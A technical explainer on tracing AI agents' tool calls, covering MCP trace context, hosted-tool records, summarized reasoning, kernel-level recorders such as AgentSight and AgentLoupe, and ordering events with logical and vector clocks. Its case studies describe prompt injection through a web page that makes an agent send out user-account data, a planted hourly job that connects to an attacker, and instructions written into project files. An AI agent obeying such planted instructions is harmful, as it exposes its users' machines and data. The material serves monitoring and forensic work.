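Retries by the client can also mislead a reader. If the connection breaks during a reply, the client has to send the request again under a new request ID. This is harmless for a documentation query, but if the tool issues refunds, the server may have paid one before the connection broke and then pay another on the retry. The client's trace would then have one failed call and one successful call, so a reader would count one refund instead of two.

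### Joining the two records

Trace context lets the server link its spans to the client's. For the documentation query, it works as follows:

1. The harness's MCP client starts a span for the query.
2. The client adds a value called `traceparent` to the request's metadata.
3. The server reads the value and starts a span with the same trace identifier and the client's span as its parent.
4. The server passes the context on when it calls the search service, with its own span as the new parent.
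5. Each program exports its spans to shared storage, which assembles them into one tree.

A `traceparent` value looks like this (the identifiers are invented):

```text
00-7c1d4e0a95b24f3e8a6601d2c9f3b7e4-5be20f91a7c4d386-01
```

The four parts are the format version, the trace identifier, the caller's span identifier and a flag. A flag of `01` means the caller has sampled the trace. If the flag is `00`, a server that copies the caller's sampling decision won't export its spans.

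The July 2026 Model Context Protocol specification reserves the name `traceparent` and fixes its format, but doesn't require clients to send it. The proposal behind this change mostly documents what the C# SDK and other software already did. It was meant to stop developers from choosing different names for the same field, which would break the link between traces.

Support for tracing depends on the SDK. According to the Model Context Protocol's *OpenTelemetry*, every server built with the official Python SDK creates a span for each message it handles, and the client and server join their traces automatically if both use the SDK. The span has the tool's name, the request ID and an error status. It doesn't cover the cache or the shortened answer, so the server's developer has to record those separately. The SDK doesn't include an exporter, so nothing collects the spans by default. FastMCP,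 a framework for building servers, has the same default and also lets developers turn the spans off. The Ruby SDK passes the identifiers to the server's code but creates no spans, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*.

According to a talk published by AI Engineer, a server's internal work is visible only if the server creates spans, receives the caller's context and exports to the same destination as the caller. In the talk's example, the joined trace of a page fetch showed separately about 350 milliseconds of web requests and the time the server then spent converting the page to Markdown.

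The export condition is the hardest to meet when another company runs the server, because that company has little reason to send its telemetry to customers. Langfuse notes that separate traces can be useful when different teams manage the client and the server. When the traces are separate, an investigator has to ask the server's owner for its records. The trace identifier makes those records much easier to find, if the server received the identifier and the owner hasn't deleted the records.

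### A joined record is still the server's account

Matching identifiers show that two records are labeled as belonging to the same request, but not that either record is accurate. A faulty server could create a span that marks a search as successful before the search finishes, or create no span for a database write. In either case, the joined trace would look as complete as an accurate one.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers trace agents' evidence and actions, distinguishes a record's origin (how it was produced) from its assurance (how well it is protected against later changes). In the joined trace of the documentation query, the client's and the server's spans have different origins, even though a viewer draws them as one tree. Cryptographic signatures could improve the assurance of both, but they would not correct a record that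 was false when it was signed.

Few systems offer even that protection. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works and found little reporting of tamper-evident traces or of traces attested by trusted hardware. They found the works by following citations from an initial set of 15, so they may have missed some systems. They also warn that a tool result can influence an action without justifying it. Even a perfect record of the documentation server's work therefore wouldn't establish that the nine-day-old page was correct.

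A log kept by someone who didn't help write the server's trace is better evidence. If a separate company runs the search service, its access log should contain two requests from the documentation server, about two seconds apart.

### Hosted tools

A hosted tool runs on the provider's machines during a model call, so the harness has no execution of its own to record. It receives whatever description the provider includes in the response. Anthropic's *Web search tool* and *Server tools*, and OpenAI's *Web search*, describe quite different records:

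| Event | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The model searches the web | The query | Usually the query, but not always |
| The search finds pages | Address, title and age of each page; the text only in encrypted form | A list of sources, if the request asks for it |
| The model opens a page | The page's text, from the separate fetch tool | An entry for the action, without the text |
| The model searches within a page | No separate entry | An entry for the action |
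| Code filters the results | The output of the code | No entry described |

ExOpenAI, a third-party client library, lists only four fields in OpenAI's search record: an identifier, a type, a status and an action. *ChatGPT-interpreted vs Raw*, a set of tests by an individual developer, includes the option to request sources. A list of sources helps an investigator find the pages, but they may have changed since the run.

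Anthropic's search tool returns encrypted page text, which the harness has to send back in later requests so the model can read it again. The harness's log can therefore contain the exact material the model used, but encrypted so the operator can't read it. The readable parts are quotations of up to 150 characters attached to the model's citations.

Even a full list of search results may not match what the model read. In newer versions of the search tool, Claude by default writes code that filters the results before they reach its context window. If a search returns ten pages and the code prints three lines from two of them, the response still lists all ten, and a reader might conclude that the model ignored the other eight when it never saw them. The code's output shows what the model read. If the developer has set `response_inclusion` to `excluded`, the response omits the search results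 that completed code has used, so the reader can't check what the filter removed.

Developers can turn filtering off by setting `allowed_callers` to `["direct"]`. The model then receives every result, which uses more tokens, but the page text is still encrypted. Operators who need to know exactly which text the model read are better off running the search in the harness and saving the text it passes to the model.

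Two features of Anthropic's responses can also lead instrumentation to record a hosted tool call wrongly:

- A failed search still arrives with the HTTP status 200, which normally means success. The error is inside the response, so instrumentation that checks only the status will record a successful search.
- If the model requests a hosted tool and one of the harness's own tools together, Anthropic waits for the harness's result before it runs the hosted tool. The first response contains a request for a tool that hasn't run yet, and the result arrives in a later response. Instrumentation has to match the two by identifier.

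The first error could make it look as though a model had checked the web when it had answered from memory. The second could make the trace list a page fetch before a command that ran earlier.

### Withheld and summarized reasoning

As with Codex, customers of OpenAI's hosted reasoning models can read only a summary of the reasoning. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* says this is "for safety".

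A summary is a new text about the reasoning, and it can leave out the part that explains an action. Suppose the model wrote the following before call 6 of the example run (both texts are invented):

| Text | Content |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | "The page is cut off, so there may be exceptions. I can't tell whether this function also counts from 0. I'll assume it does." |
| Summary | "Checked how the library numbers months and planned the fix." |

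The summary is accurate, but it leaves out that the model noticed the missing text and guessed. A developer who read the original reasoning would fix the server's length limit, while one who read only the summary might add an instruction to read documentation more carefully, which wouldn't help. A summary may also use different words from the model's, so searching summaries for signs that a model suspected a test can miss cases or produce false ones.

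The summary can also be empty even when the model did reason. In the forum thread *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a user reported a response with an empty summary, although 302 of its 391 output tokens were reasoning. Another participant reproduced the problem with several GPT-5 models, while the `auto` and `detailed` settings still worked.

Developers can get the raw reasoning of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, as OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains. Raw reasoning is the text the model actually produced, but it can still be wrong about why the model acted.

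### Why providers hide operations

In *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) look more broadly at what they call hidden operations: reasoning, calls between agents and tool use that customers pay for but can't observe. They counted 25 to 46 reasoning tokens per answer token for four OpenAI models. At a ratio of 25, about 96% of the output is hidden. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the ratio depends heavily on the task.

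Providers have several reasons to withhold this material:

- **Security.** Details of a system's reasoning and tools can help attackers get around its safeguards.
- **Property.** Competitors could use the reasoning to imitate the model, or copy the way a provider coordinates its agents.
- **Cost and convenience.** If customers don't depend on the internal steps, the provider can change models, prompts and tools without changing its interface. Raw reasoning is also long, repetitive and sometimes wrong, and many customers don't want it.

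Customers want the record because they pay for the work and answer for its results. They need it to find the cause of an error, or to confirm that the provider used the model and tools it advertised. Sun and colleagues argue that secrecy also gives providers an incentive to cheat, and express the extra profit as

$$P = (\hat{T}_Q T_q + \hat{C}_Q C_q) - (T_Q \check{T}_q + C_Q \check{C}_q)$$

The first bracket is the charge to the customer, and the second is the provider's actual cost. $\hat{T}_Q$ and $\hat{C}_Q$ are the reported numbers of tokens and tool calls, and $T_Q$ and $C_Q$ are the real numbers. $T_q$ and $C_q$ are the unit values of the advertised model and tools, and $\check{T}_q$ and $\check{C}_q$ are the unit values of the model and tools the provider actually used. If a provider reports 10,000 tokens at \$10 per million but runs 8,000 on a model worth \$4 per million, it charges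 10 cents for tokens worth 3.2 cents.

The provider can therefore gain by reporting more work than it did or by using cheaper components. The most serious possibility for someone reading a trace is a simulated tool call, in which the provider returns a plausible result without running the tool. For example, it could take results from an old index and describe them as coming from a live web search. The paper describes incentives and methods but doesn't document a provider that did this. The possibility is a reason to check important hosted tool calls, but not to assume they are false.

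Sun and colleagues propose that providers commit to their records without publishing them. The provider hashes each hidden operation, combines the hashes into one and gives the result to the customer. In a dispute, the provider can reveal a single operation to an auditor, who checks that it belongs to the committed set. The provider can no longer change the record unnoticed, but it could have invented an operation before computing the hashes. Running part of the service in trusted hardware could give stronger evidence of which model or tool ran. Sun and colleagues estimate that this would reduce throughput by less than 3%. Both methods need the provider's cooperation.

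Providers have stronger reasons to withhold the reasoning text than the list of operations. A provider could report the time, status and tool version of each tool call and reveal little that a competitor could use. Customers should ask for that list first, since investigators could use it to answer many of their questions.

### Checks from outside the server

Without the server's records, or without a reason to trust them, an operator can still look for the effects of a tool call. Suppose the shop's support agent from the earlier refund example issues refunds through an MCP server:

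| Check | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| State before and after the call | The account paid out \$80 when the refund was \$40 | A change that the tool made and then reversed |
| Receipt from the payment company | Two refunds of \$40, with their times and transaction numbers | Work that never reached the payment company |
| Server version | An update between two runs | A changed setting, or a false version number |
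| Hash of the tool definitions | A change in the tool's name, description or parameters | Changed code behind the same definition |

The operator should read the account's state directly from the payment company, because a faulty tool server could misreport the balance as easily as the refund. Other customers' payments can also change the balance during the call. A receipt avoids that problem if the harness sends a unique reference with each refund and the payment company stores it. If the harness reuses the reference when it repeats a request, the payment company may also be able to reject the duplicate.

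The state check can't show whether a read-only query ran, because the query changes nothing. The closest thing to proof is the access log of the service that answered it.

Under the July 2026 revision of the MCP specification, servers should include their name and version in every result, but the protocol doesn't verify either. Older servers don't include these details in each result, and version 2 of the TypeScript SDK uses the older protocol unless developers opt in to the new one, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*. Operators who run the server themselves can record a hash of its program files and settings, which is much better evidence than a version number.

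Under the revision, servers should also list their tools in a consistent order, so that the same definitions produce the same hash. Since not every server will comply, the harness should sort the tools by name before hashing them. If the hash changes between two runs, the operator can compare the stored definitions to see what changed.

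## Programs started by a tool call

A single shell command can start dozens of programs on the agent's machine. The harness normally records only the command and its result, so a record of anything else those programs did has to come from another source.

### One command and its programs

After call 3 of the example run, the harness runs the project's tests with `npm test`. Suppose that a setup script also downloads a missing package and starts a preview server, which displays the web page while the developer works on it (the times are invented):

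| Program | Running time | What the tool-call record contains |
|---|---|---|
| The shell that runs `npm test` | 21 seconds | The command, its output and exit code 1 |
| The test runner | 20 seconds | The text it printed |
| Four workers that run the tests | 3 to 9 seconds each | Only what the test runner printed about them |
| The package download | 0.4 seconds | Nothing, because the script discards its output |
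| The preview server | Still running after the call | Nothing |

The exit code is 1 because two tests failed, and it would still be 1 without the download or the server. But if the agent runs `npm test | tail -200` to shorten the output, most shells by default return the exit code of `tail`, which is 0 even when tests fail.

When the agent edits the shared date module after call 9, the server detects the change and rebuilds several files. The trace omits the server and records only the edit to the module, so a reader who finds the other changed files may wrongly suspect the agent of editing them.

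In recent versions of Claude Code, the span for a shell command names the command's first program if that program is on a fixed list, so the span for an `npm` command would contain `npm`. Anthropic lists no field for the process ID (the number the operating system gives each running program) or for other programs that the command starts. After a successful `git commit`, Claude Code can also record the new commit's identifier.

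Programs can also add their own spans. When trace-context propagation is on, Claude Code passes its trace context to every shell command, and Anthropic says any spans the command's programs emit then appear under the tool call. This identifies the exact call, but it only works for programs with instrumentation, and a package download usually has none. The developer must also tell those programs where to send their spans, because Claude Code doesn't pass on its own export settings.

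### Reported and observed evidence

*ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) distinguishes what an agent's software reported from what was observed on the machine. A logged command is a report and doesn't prove that the program ran. An operating system record that a process opened a connection is an observation, but it doesn't identify the agent or tool call that led to it.

Matching events to tool calls by time alone is unreliable when several programs run at once. If two subagents run commands in the same second, either could have caused a file change recorded in that second. Wong and Chen argue that a false link can do more damage than an admitted gap, because it can lead people to blame one agent for what another did.

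The harness could prevent much of this uncertainty. According to *AgentCgroup* (2026), a study of the computing resources that agents use, agent frameworks start a separate process for each tool call. The harness can therefore log the ID of that first process with the tool-call identifier. It should also log the start time, because operating systems reuse process IDs. A reader with a separate record of process starts could then follow the process tree from the shell to the download. Without the ID, software has to infer which process belongs to which call.

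### How AgentSight joins the two

*AgentSight* infers the link from outside the agent using eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. An administrator attaches each program to a kind of event, such as the start of a process. The program then runs every time that event occurs, so it doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

AgentSight works in four steps:

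1. It reads the agent's traffic with the model inside the encryption library, where the text is still readable.
2. It records process starts, file opens and network connections, and discards events that don't come from the agent or its descendants in the process tree.
3. It links each model response to later events using three signals: descent from the agent's process, a time window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, and matching text, such as a file name that appears in both the response and a system call.
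4. It gives the combined log to a second language model, which looks for suspicious behavior.

In the example run, the response to call 3 contains `npm test`, and a shell running the same command starts almost immediately, so both time and text match. The download begins several seconds later, outside the time window, and its package name doesn't appear in the response, so only process descent connects it to the command.

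The researchers timed Claude Code on three tasks, running each task three times with AgentSight and three times without. With AgentSight, compiling a repository took 0.4% longer, studying one took 3.4% longer and writing code took 4.9% longer. In one of three case studies, hidden instructions on a web page made an agent send the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model identified the attack. The other two case studies covered an agent that kept repeating a failed search and a team of six agents that delayed each other by locking files.

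The AgentSight paper claims that the three signals "definitively establish causal relationships", but it doesn't measure how often the links are wrong. Its case studies are evidence that AgentSight can capture an important chain of events, but they aren't evidence that it usually assigns each event to the right response.

### Effects that continue through files

Tracking the processes descended from the agent's shell isn't enough when the agent leaves something for an unrelated program to use. For example, if the agent creates a scheduled job, the system's scheduler starts it, possibly hours later. Containers can cause a similar problem in ordinary work, because a background service, rather than the agent's shell, usually starts the programs inside them.

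*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses eBPF to attach a label to each interaction with the model and pass it to whatever the interaction affects. A new process inherits its parent's label. When a labeled process writes a file, AgentLoupe stores the label with the file, and a program that later opens or runs the file receives the label. Labels also travel through network sockets. When the user sends a new, independent prompt, AgentLoupe creates a fresh label and keeps a reference to the old one, so that one label doesn't spread over the whole session.

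*Agent-Warden* links processes and files but doesn't record prompts. It marks the agent's process and spreads the mark according to four rules:

- A child process inherits its parent's mark.
- A marked process marks any regular file it writes.
- A process that reads a marked file becomes marked.
- When a marked child process ends, its parent becomes marked.

If $\tau_u = 1$ means that $u$ has a mark, an event that can carry influence from $u$ to $v$ updates $v$ as follows, where $\lor$ means "or":

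$$\tau_v \leftarrow \tau_v \lor \tau_u$$

The update never removes a mark. If the developer's editor opens a file that the preview server rebuilt, the editor becomes marked, and so does every file it saves from then on. A mark on a file therefore means only that the agent may have influenced the file, not that the agent wrote it or that it contains any of the agent's data.

| | AgentSight | AgentLoupe | Agent-Warden |
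|---|---|---|---|
| What it links | A model response to the actions of the agent's processes | A model interaction to processes, files and sockets, including later programs outside the agent's process tree | Processes to the files they read and write, and those files to later readers |
| How it links them | Descent, time and matching text | Labels passed on by the kernel | Marks passed on by the kernel |
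| Question it can answer | Which response led to this command? | Which interaction led to this delayed action? | Did anything from the agent reach this file or program? |
| Added running time | 0.4–4.9% | 4.5–8.0% | 0.2–3.5% |

The overheads come from different machines and workloads, so they can't be used to rank the three systems. Bao and colleagues also measured AgentSight on their own machine, over five runs per task, and found an overhead of 1.7% to 4.5%. Most of AgentLoupe's overhead came from passing labels on. For compilation, its overhead was 7.7% with labels and effectively zero (−0.1%) without them.

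Both of AgentLoupe's case studies involve delayed harm. In the first, an agent created an hourly job that opened a connection to an attacker, and the label linked that connection to the original request. In the second, one session wrote an instruction into a project file, and an independent session later read it and ran an unwanted command. Bao and colleagues explain why AgentSight's design should miss both links, but they leave a direct comparison for future work. They also haven't measured how often labels spread too far or fail to spread.

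In the test of Agent-Warden, a script wrote and renamed a file, and an independent program then read it. Langfuse's trace covered the instrumented agent but not the program that read the file. Agent-Warden reconstructed the full chain in all 30 runs for each of its two storage methods on each of two types of processor. Every run followed the same script, so the result shows that the rules work consistently, but not how many false links would appear on a busy machine. Agent-Warden's overhead was measured during a synthetic burst of process and file operations, without any waiting for a model that could have made the slowdown less noticeable.

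Agent-Warden misses some ways of reading and writing files, and doesn't follow network connections. It can mark a parent that never used its child's output, or the wrong parent if the original has already ended. File marks also disappear when the machine restarts, and sometimes when it runs short of memory, so an unmarked file isn't proof that the agent had no influence on it.

### ExecWeave's rule for uncertain links

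ExecWeave keeps reported and observed events in separate files and combines them in a graph. On Windows, macOS and Linux, it can poll the machine by listing the running processes and connections at regular intervals. It also receives notifications of changed files, but these don't identify the program that made the change. A stronger option for Linux uses `strace`, which follows a program's system calls.

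An optional component links logged commands to processes. For each command, it looks for process starts in a window of up to three seconds, which closes sooner if the tool call returns or the agent issues another command. A process is a candidate if its program name or arguments fit the command. With $K(s)$ as the set of candidates for command $s$, and $\bot$ meaning no link, the rule is:

$$\phi(s) = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } K(s) = \{r\} \\ \bot & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

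ExecWeave therefore makes a link only if exactly one process fits. It labels the link as inferred and not causal, and gives it a low evidence grade. Each link also has a score between 0.80 and 0.95 that depends on the type of match. Wong and Chen state that this score is not a probability.

Suppose two subagents run `git status` at nearly the same moment. If ExecWeave observes both processes and both fit a command, it doesn't link the command to either. But if polling misses the second subagent's process, ExecWeave can wrongly link that subagent's command to the first subagent's process, the only one it observed.

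Wong and Chen tested both situations with artificial event streams in which they knew the right answer. When several processes fit, the component made no link, but a version that always chose the nearest candidate made false links. When they removed the true process and left one that fit, the component could link the command to the wrong process. A much simpler rule, based only on the program's path, did equally well, so these tests are no evidence that the more complex matching is more accurate.

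They also recorded one real run, with the agent framework AutoGen and a small local model. All four model requests succeeded, and ExecWeave detected the connection to the model server. But all three links from agents to processes led to the same framework process, and when agents share a process, the process ID can't be used to tell which agent did what.

### How often polling sees a short process

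Suppose a process runs for a time $L$ and the recorder polls every $D$. The process can start at any point between two polls, and the recorder sees it only if the next poll comes before it ends. The probability is therefore about

$$P(\text{seen}) \approx \min\left(1, \frac{L}{D}\right)$$

Wong and Chen measured this by starting a short process at random moments, 30 times for each combination of running time and polling interval. The next table compares some of their results with the formula. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval.

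| Running time | Polling interval | Expected share seen | Measured share seen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 ms | 20 ms | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.42–0.75 |
| 16 ms | 500 ms | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.11 |
| 36 ms | 50 ms | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.39–0.73 |
| 61 ms | 100 ms | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.52–0.83 |
| 263 ms | 500 ms | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.27–0.61 |
| 513 ms | 500 ms | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89–1.00 |

Chance alone could explain the difference for the 61-millisecond process. With 30 trials, the standard error is about 0.09, so the observed share of 0.70 is only one standard error above the expected share.

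Chance is a poor explanation for the 16-millisecond process at a 20-millisecond interval. The formula predicts about 25 sightings, but the recorder saw the process 18 times, and the expected share lies outside the confidence interval. There are two likely reasons:

- The process was probably visible for less than 16 milliseconds. The researchers told it to sleep for 5, and the other 11 went to starting it, ending it and confirming its end. The same overhead is only about a fifth of the 61-millisecond process's running time, so it matters less there.
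- The real polling interval was probably longer than 20 milliseconds, because each poll takes time and the operating system can delay the next one.

Either a visible time of 12 milliseconds or a real interval of 27 milliseconds would give the measured 0.60. Wong and Chen mention startup and scheduling delays but didn't measure their effects separately.

In the example run, a recorder that polls once a second has about a 40% chance of detecting the 0.4-second download. A record with no download is therefore weak evidence that none happened. Polling every 100 milliseconds should detect it, but requires more processing.

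Even ExecWeave's present cost is high. Wong and Chen ran the same file and process operations with and without polling:

| Workload | File operations | Typical time without ExecWeave | Typical time with ExecWeave | Median increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | 64 | 0.09 s | 0.47 s | 408.8% |
| Medium | 4,000 | 1.29 s | 2.39 s | 85.2% |
| Long | 20,000 | 4.12 s | 6.69 s | 62.3% |

The largest percentage slowdown comes mostly from a fixed startup time on a very short job. But the added time grows from about 0.4 to 2.6 seconds as the work increases, so startup accounts for only part of it. An agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model would probably slow down by a smaller percentage, but Wong and Chen didn't measure this. All their measurements come from one Linux setup.

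### Choosing a recording method

| Method | Question it answers | Cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper log, written by the harness around each command | What did the agent run, and what came back? | Very low | Programs the command started |
| File-system snapshots | Which files differ after this call? | Storage and copying time | Which program changed them, files only read, and network use |
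| Polling | Which longer-running programs and connections were there? | 62.3–408.8% more time in ExecWeave's tests | Short processes and connections |
| Kernel events | Which programs started, and which files and hosts did they use? | 0.2–8.0% more time in the three eBPF studies; administrator rights | Events the recorder doesn't cover or drops |

A wrapper log is enough to debug most failed commands, especially if it includes the process ID. For a coding agent, snapshots of the project's files are also useful because the files usually matter most. Cline, a coding agent, saves a snapshot in a separate Git repository after every tool use, including shell commands. In the example run, comparing the snapshots from before and after the tests could reveal the downloaded package, if the snapshots include its folder.

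Claude Code's checkpoints cover changes made with its file-editing tools, but Anthropic warns that they don't track files modified by shell commands. For the Agent SDK, Anthropic describes an exception for files that an editing tool had already modified in the main conversation. A checkpoint can therefore undo edits, but it isn't a complete record of changes.

Polling seems the least attractive choice on Linux, since in these studies it added more overhead than kernel events and recorded less. The comparison isn't exact, because the workloads differed and another polling tool might be faster. Polling is still useful on systems without eBPF, or for finding servers that a run left behind, since those last long enough for even a slow poll to catch.

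Kernel events are the best choice when an investigator must know which programs ran. They can also fill gaps in command logs. *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) describes an attack investigation tool that uses process-start events to rebuild commands missing from the shell's log.

A kernel recorder can miss most events. Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, tested five open-source recorders with bursts of 50,000 operations of a known type. The four that build a graph of events as they record lost 90% to 100% of the events in most workloads. The fifth, eAudit, writes a plain stream of events and lost none, with an overhead of 5.9% for network operations and 12% for file operations. Losses when recording agents could be much smaller, because agents seldom produce such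 intense bursts and the tests didn't include the recorders built for agents.

An operator can run the same kind of test before relying on a recorder. If a script starts 1,000 short programs and the recorder lists 930, the loss is $1 - 930/1000 = 7\%$. The test should be at least as busy as the agent's heaviest commands.

The operator should also find out whether the recorder logs attempts or completed operations. Houssel and colleagues note that the kernel may refuse an operation after a recorder has logged its start, so a record of an attempt to open a password file does not prove that the agent read it. Most types of eBPF program need a second record at the end of the operation to show whether it was completed, which roughly doubles the work per event.

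On Linux, the operator can simplify attribution by running each tool call in its own control group, a set of processes that the kernel manages together. New processes normally join their parent's group, so the preview server would still belong to the test command's group after the call ended. Houssel and colleagues found that limiting a recorder to one group also reduced its overhead. For process starts, it was 0.45% when the kernel selected the group's events before running the eBPF program, and 1.66% when the recorder collected all events and filtered them afterwards.

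## The order and timing of events

A trace can contain every action of a run and still put them in the wrong order. Investigators need the correct order to tell, for example, whether an agent knew about a test failure before it merged a change. They can use timestamps to work out the order, but a single tool call has several timestamps, which may come from different clocks.

### The times of one tool call

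For the test command after call 3 of the example run, the times could be as follows, in seconds after call 3 began (all values are invented):

| Event | Time | What can record it |
|---|---|---|
| The model finishes writing the tool call | 4.2 | Inference server, or a harness that receives the response in pieces |
| The harness dispatches the call | 4.3 | Harness |
| The tests begin | 4.5 | Operating system |
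| The tests end | 25.5 | Operating system |
| The result enters a model input | 25.8 | Harness, at the start of call 4 |
| The record of the call reaches storage | 30.0 | Storage platform |

A span has one start time and one end time, which record only two of the six times, and the instrumentation determines which two. If the span starts at dispatch, any time the call spends in a queue looks like execution time. OpenTelemetry's *Tracing API* also lets a program supply its own timestamps, so an event attached to a span can have a time before the span's start or after its end, and the specification doesn't require a correction.

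Sorting records by arrival is even riskier, because the SDK exports a span only after it ends. A long test run can therefore appear after a short call that started later.

Streaming makes the first two times in the table harder to tell apart. Suppose a response contains two tool calls. The model finishes writing the first at 2.0 seconds and the second at 3.5, and the response ends at 3.6. Some harnesses wait for the whole response before running any tools, while others could start the first tool at 2.0 seconds. The tool span would then start 1.6 seconds before the model-call span ends. A reader who takes the end of the model call as the time of the request would think the tool started before the model requested it.

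The text that the model writes between 2.0 and 3.6 seconds also isn't a reaction to the first tool's result, even if that result arrives at 2.5 seconds, because the model can't read the result until the next call unless the provider runs the tool itself. A harness can make this clear by adding a timestamped event to the model-call span whenever it receives a complete tool call.

### Lamport's "happened before" relation

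Computer scientists faced this problem long before there were AI agents. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined order without using physical clocks. An event $a$ happened before an event $b$, written $a \to b$, in these cases:

- Both belong to the same process, and $a$ comes first in it.
- $a$ is the sending of a message, and $b$ is the receipt of that message.
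- There is an event $c$ such that $a \to c$ and $c \to b$.

Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other. If $a$ happened before $b$, written $a \to b$, then $a$ could have affected $b$, but did not necessarily do so.

Lamport also described a logical clock, which is a counter. Each process increases its counter between events and includes the value in every message, and the receiver moves its own counter past that value. If $C(a)$ is the count at event $a$, then

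$$a \to b \;\Rightarrow\; C(a) < C(b)$$

An event with a lower number didn't necessarily happen before one with a higher number. If one agent's event is numbered 3 and another agent's is numbered 7, the two may still be concurrent.

The span tree also gives less information about order than it seems to. In the example run, the test command and the documentation query are both children of the `invoke_agent` span. The tree shows that each was part of the run, but not that the test result led to the query. To check whether it could have, a reader has to look for the test result in the input of the model call that requested the query. Even if the result is there, the model might have made the same query without it.

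### Two parallel calls to one file

Models can request several tools in one response. *W&D* (2026), a paper on research agents, describes how this saves model calls and waiting time. The survey *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the practice as relatively safe for tools that only read. Tools that write can cause race conditions, in which the outcome depends on which operation finishes first.

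Suppose, in another run on the same project, the model requests `read_file` and `edit_file` together, both for `datepicker.js`. The edit adds `+ 1` to the month because the date library counts months from 0. The edit runs on the agent's machine, while the read goes through a tool server that shares the folder and whose clock is 0.5 seconds behind. The harness starts both calls at 0 seconds and logs the results in the order the model requested them.

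| | `read_file` | `edit_file` |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the log | First | Second |
| Real time of the file operation | 1.1 s | 0.8 s |
| Recorded time | 0.6 s | 0.8 s |
| Result | `month + 1` | "Edit applied" |

The log position and the timestamps give the same wrong order, so a reader would conclude that the file already contained `+ 1` and that the edit added a second one.

Lamport's first two rules don't put the file operations in order, because neither tool sent the other a message. The information passed through the file, outside the trace. In a similar case from Lamport, someone submits a request on one computer and then telephones a friend, who submits another request on a different computer. The second request can get the earlier timestamp because the system has no record of the phone call.

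*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for distributed agents, suggests treating a timestamp $t$ as an interval, $[t - \varepsilon, t + \varepsilon]$, where $\varepsilon$ is the possible clock error. Timestamps show the order of two events only if their intervals don't overlap. If the server's clock may be off by up to 0.5 seconds, the read happened between 0.1 and 1.1 seconds. The edit at 0.8 falls inside that interval, so the order is unknown.

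The reader can narrow the interval if the server also logged when the request arrived and when the reply left. Suppose the server recorded −0.4 and 0.7 seconds for these, and the harness received the reply at 1.3. The request can't have arrived before the harness sent it at 0, and the reply can't have left after it was received. If $\theta$ is the server's clock minus the harness's clock, and it stayed constant during the call, then

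$$0.7 - 1.3 \;\le\; \theta \;\le\; -0.4 - 0$$

The server was therefore between 0.4 and 0.6 seconds slow, and the read happened between 1.0 and 1.2 seconds, after the edit. The file's content confirms this order if a snapshot from before the calls contains `month` without `+ 1`.

### What the model could have known

The model requested the read and the edit before it had the result of either, so the edit can't have been a response to what the read returned, although the log order makes it look like one.

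At its next call, the model has both results, usually without timestamps. If the harness lists them in request order, the model can make the same mistake as the reader and remove the `+ 1`. A developer would then see the model undo its own correct fix, when the cause was the order of the results. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) describes this ordering in LangGraph, a widely used agent framework. Its `ToolNode` component runs the calls from one response concurrently and returns the results in request order, while their effects occur in order of completion.

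Anyone interpreting such a log needs to know which tools the harness can run at the same time. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a research agent that runs tools in parallel by default but marks eleven of them to run one at a time. *Agentao* (2026) describes a harness that prevents calls to the same tool from overlapping, but this alone wouldn't prevent a read by one tool from overlapping with an edit by another.

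Models can also act on information that was correct when they read it but has since changed. *CoAgent* (2026) points out that a value in the model's context stays the same after the original changes, until something triggers a new read or sends an update. If the model acts before then, the trace shows the new value before the action, even though the model had only the old one.

Khan tested how much this matters by keeping an agent's context fixed and replacing only one shared value with an outdated one. In a task that assigned priorities to support tickets, the outdated value changed the decision in 150 of 200 cases. In a second test, the outdated value was always a missing one, and the effect depended heavily on the agent's role. A reviewer's decision changed in all 43 cases, while the decision of an editor that wrote its text independently of what it read changed in none of 100.

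Khan also searched 600 existing traces of multi-agent systems for actions based on outdated shared values and found none. Few of those systems had agents that read and then wrote shared data, and Khan's software couldn't parse the other half of the collection. The problem seems rare in systems that communicate by messages, but the result is little reassurance for operators whose agents share files or databases.

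### Messages between agents

With several agents, a reader has to ask what each one had received at the time of its decision. Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, gives the example of a code review:

1. A testing agent reports that a change has passed the required tests.
2. The report reaches the agent that decides whether to merge the change.
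3. The testing agent finds a failure in a later test and sends a second report.
4. The merging agent approves the change while the second report is still on its way.

The merging agent couldn't have known about the failure, but a log sorted by sending time lists the failure before the merge, so the agent seems to have ignored it.

Bollig's software tracks this with vector clocks. Each agent keeps one number for every agent in the system, counting that agent's events that could have affected it so far. Each message carries the sender's numbers. The receiver takes the larger of the two values for each agent, then adds 1 to its own count. If $V_e(B)$ is the number for agent $B$ after event $e$ at another agent, then the $k$th event of $B$ happened before $e$ exactly when

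$$V_e(B) \geq k$$

If the failure was the testing agent's sixth event and the merging agent's number for the testing agent was 4, the merging agent had no information about the failure. Unlike Lamport's counter, a vector clock can therefore establish that two events were concurrent.

The overhead was small in Bollig's tests. With four agents, it was 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event and 1.2 KB per message, not counting the time to encode and send the data. In a different test with 32 agents, each message carried 17 KB. Both sizes include other data that the software needs for its checks, so the clocks alone would take less space.

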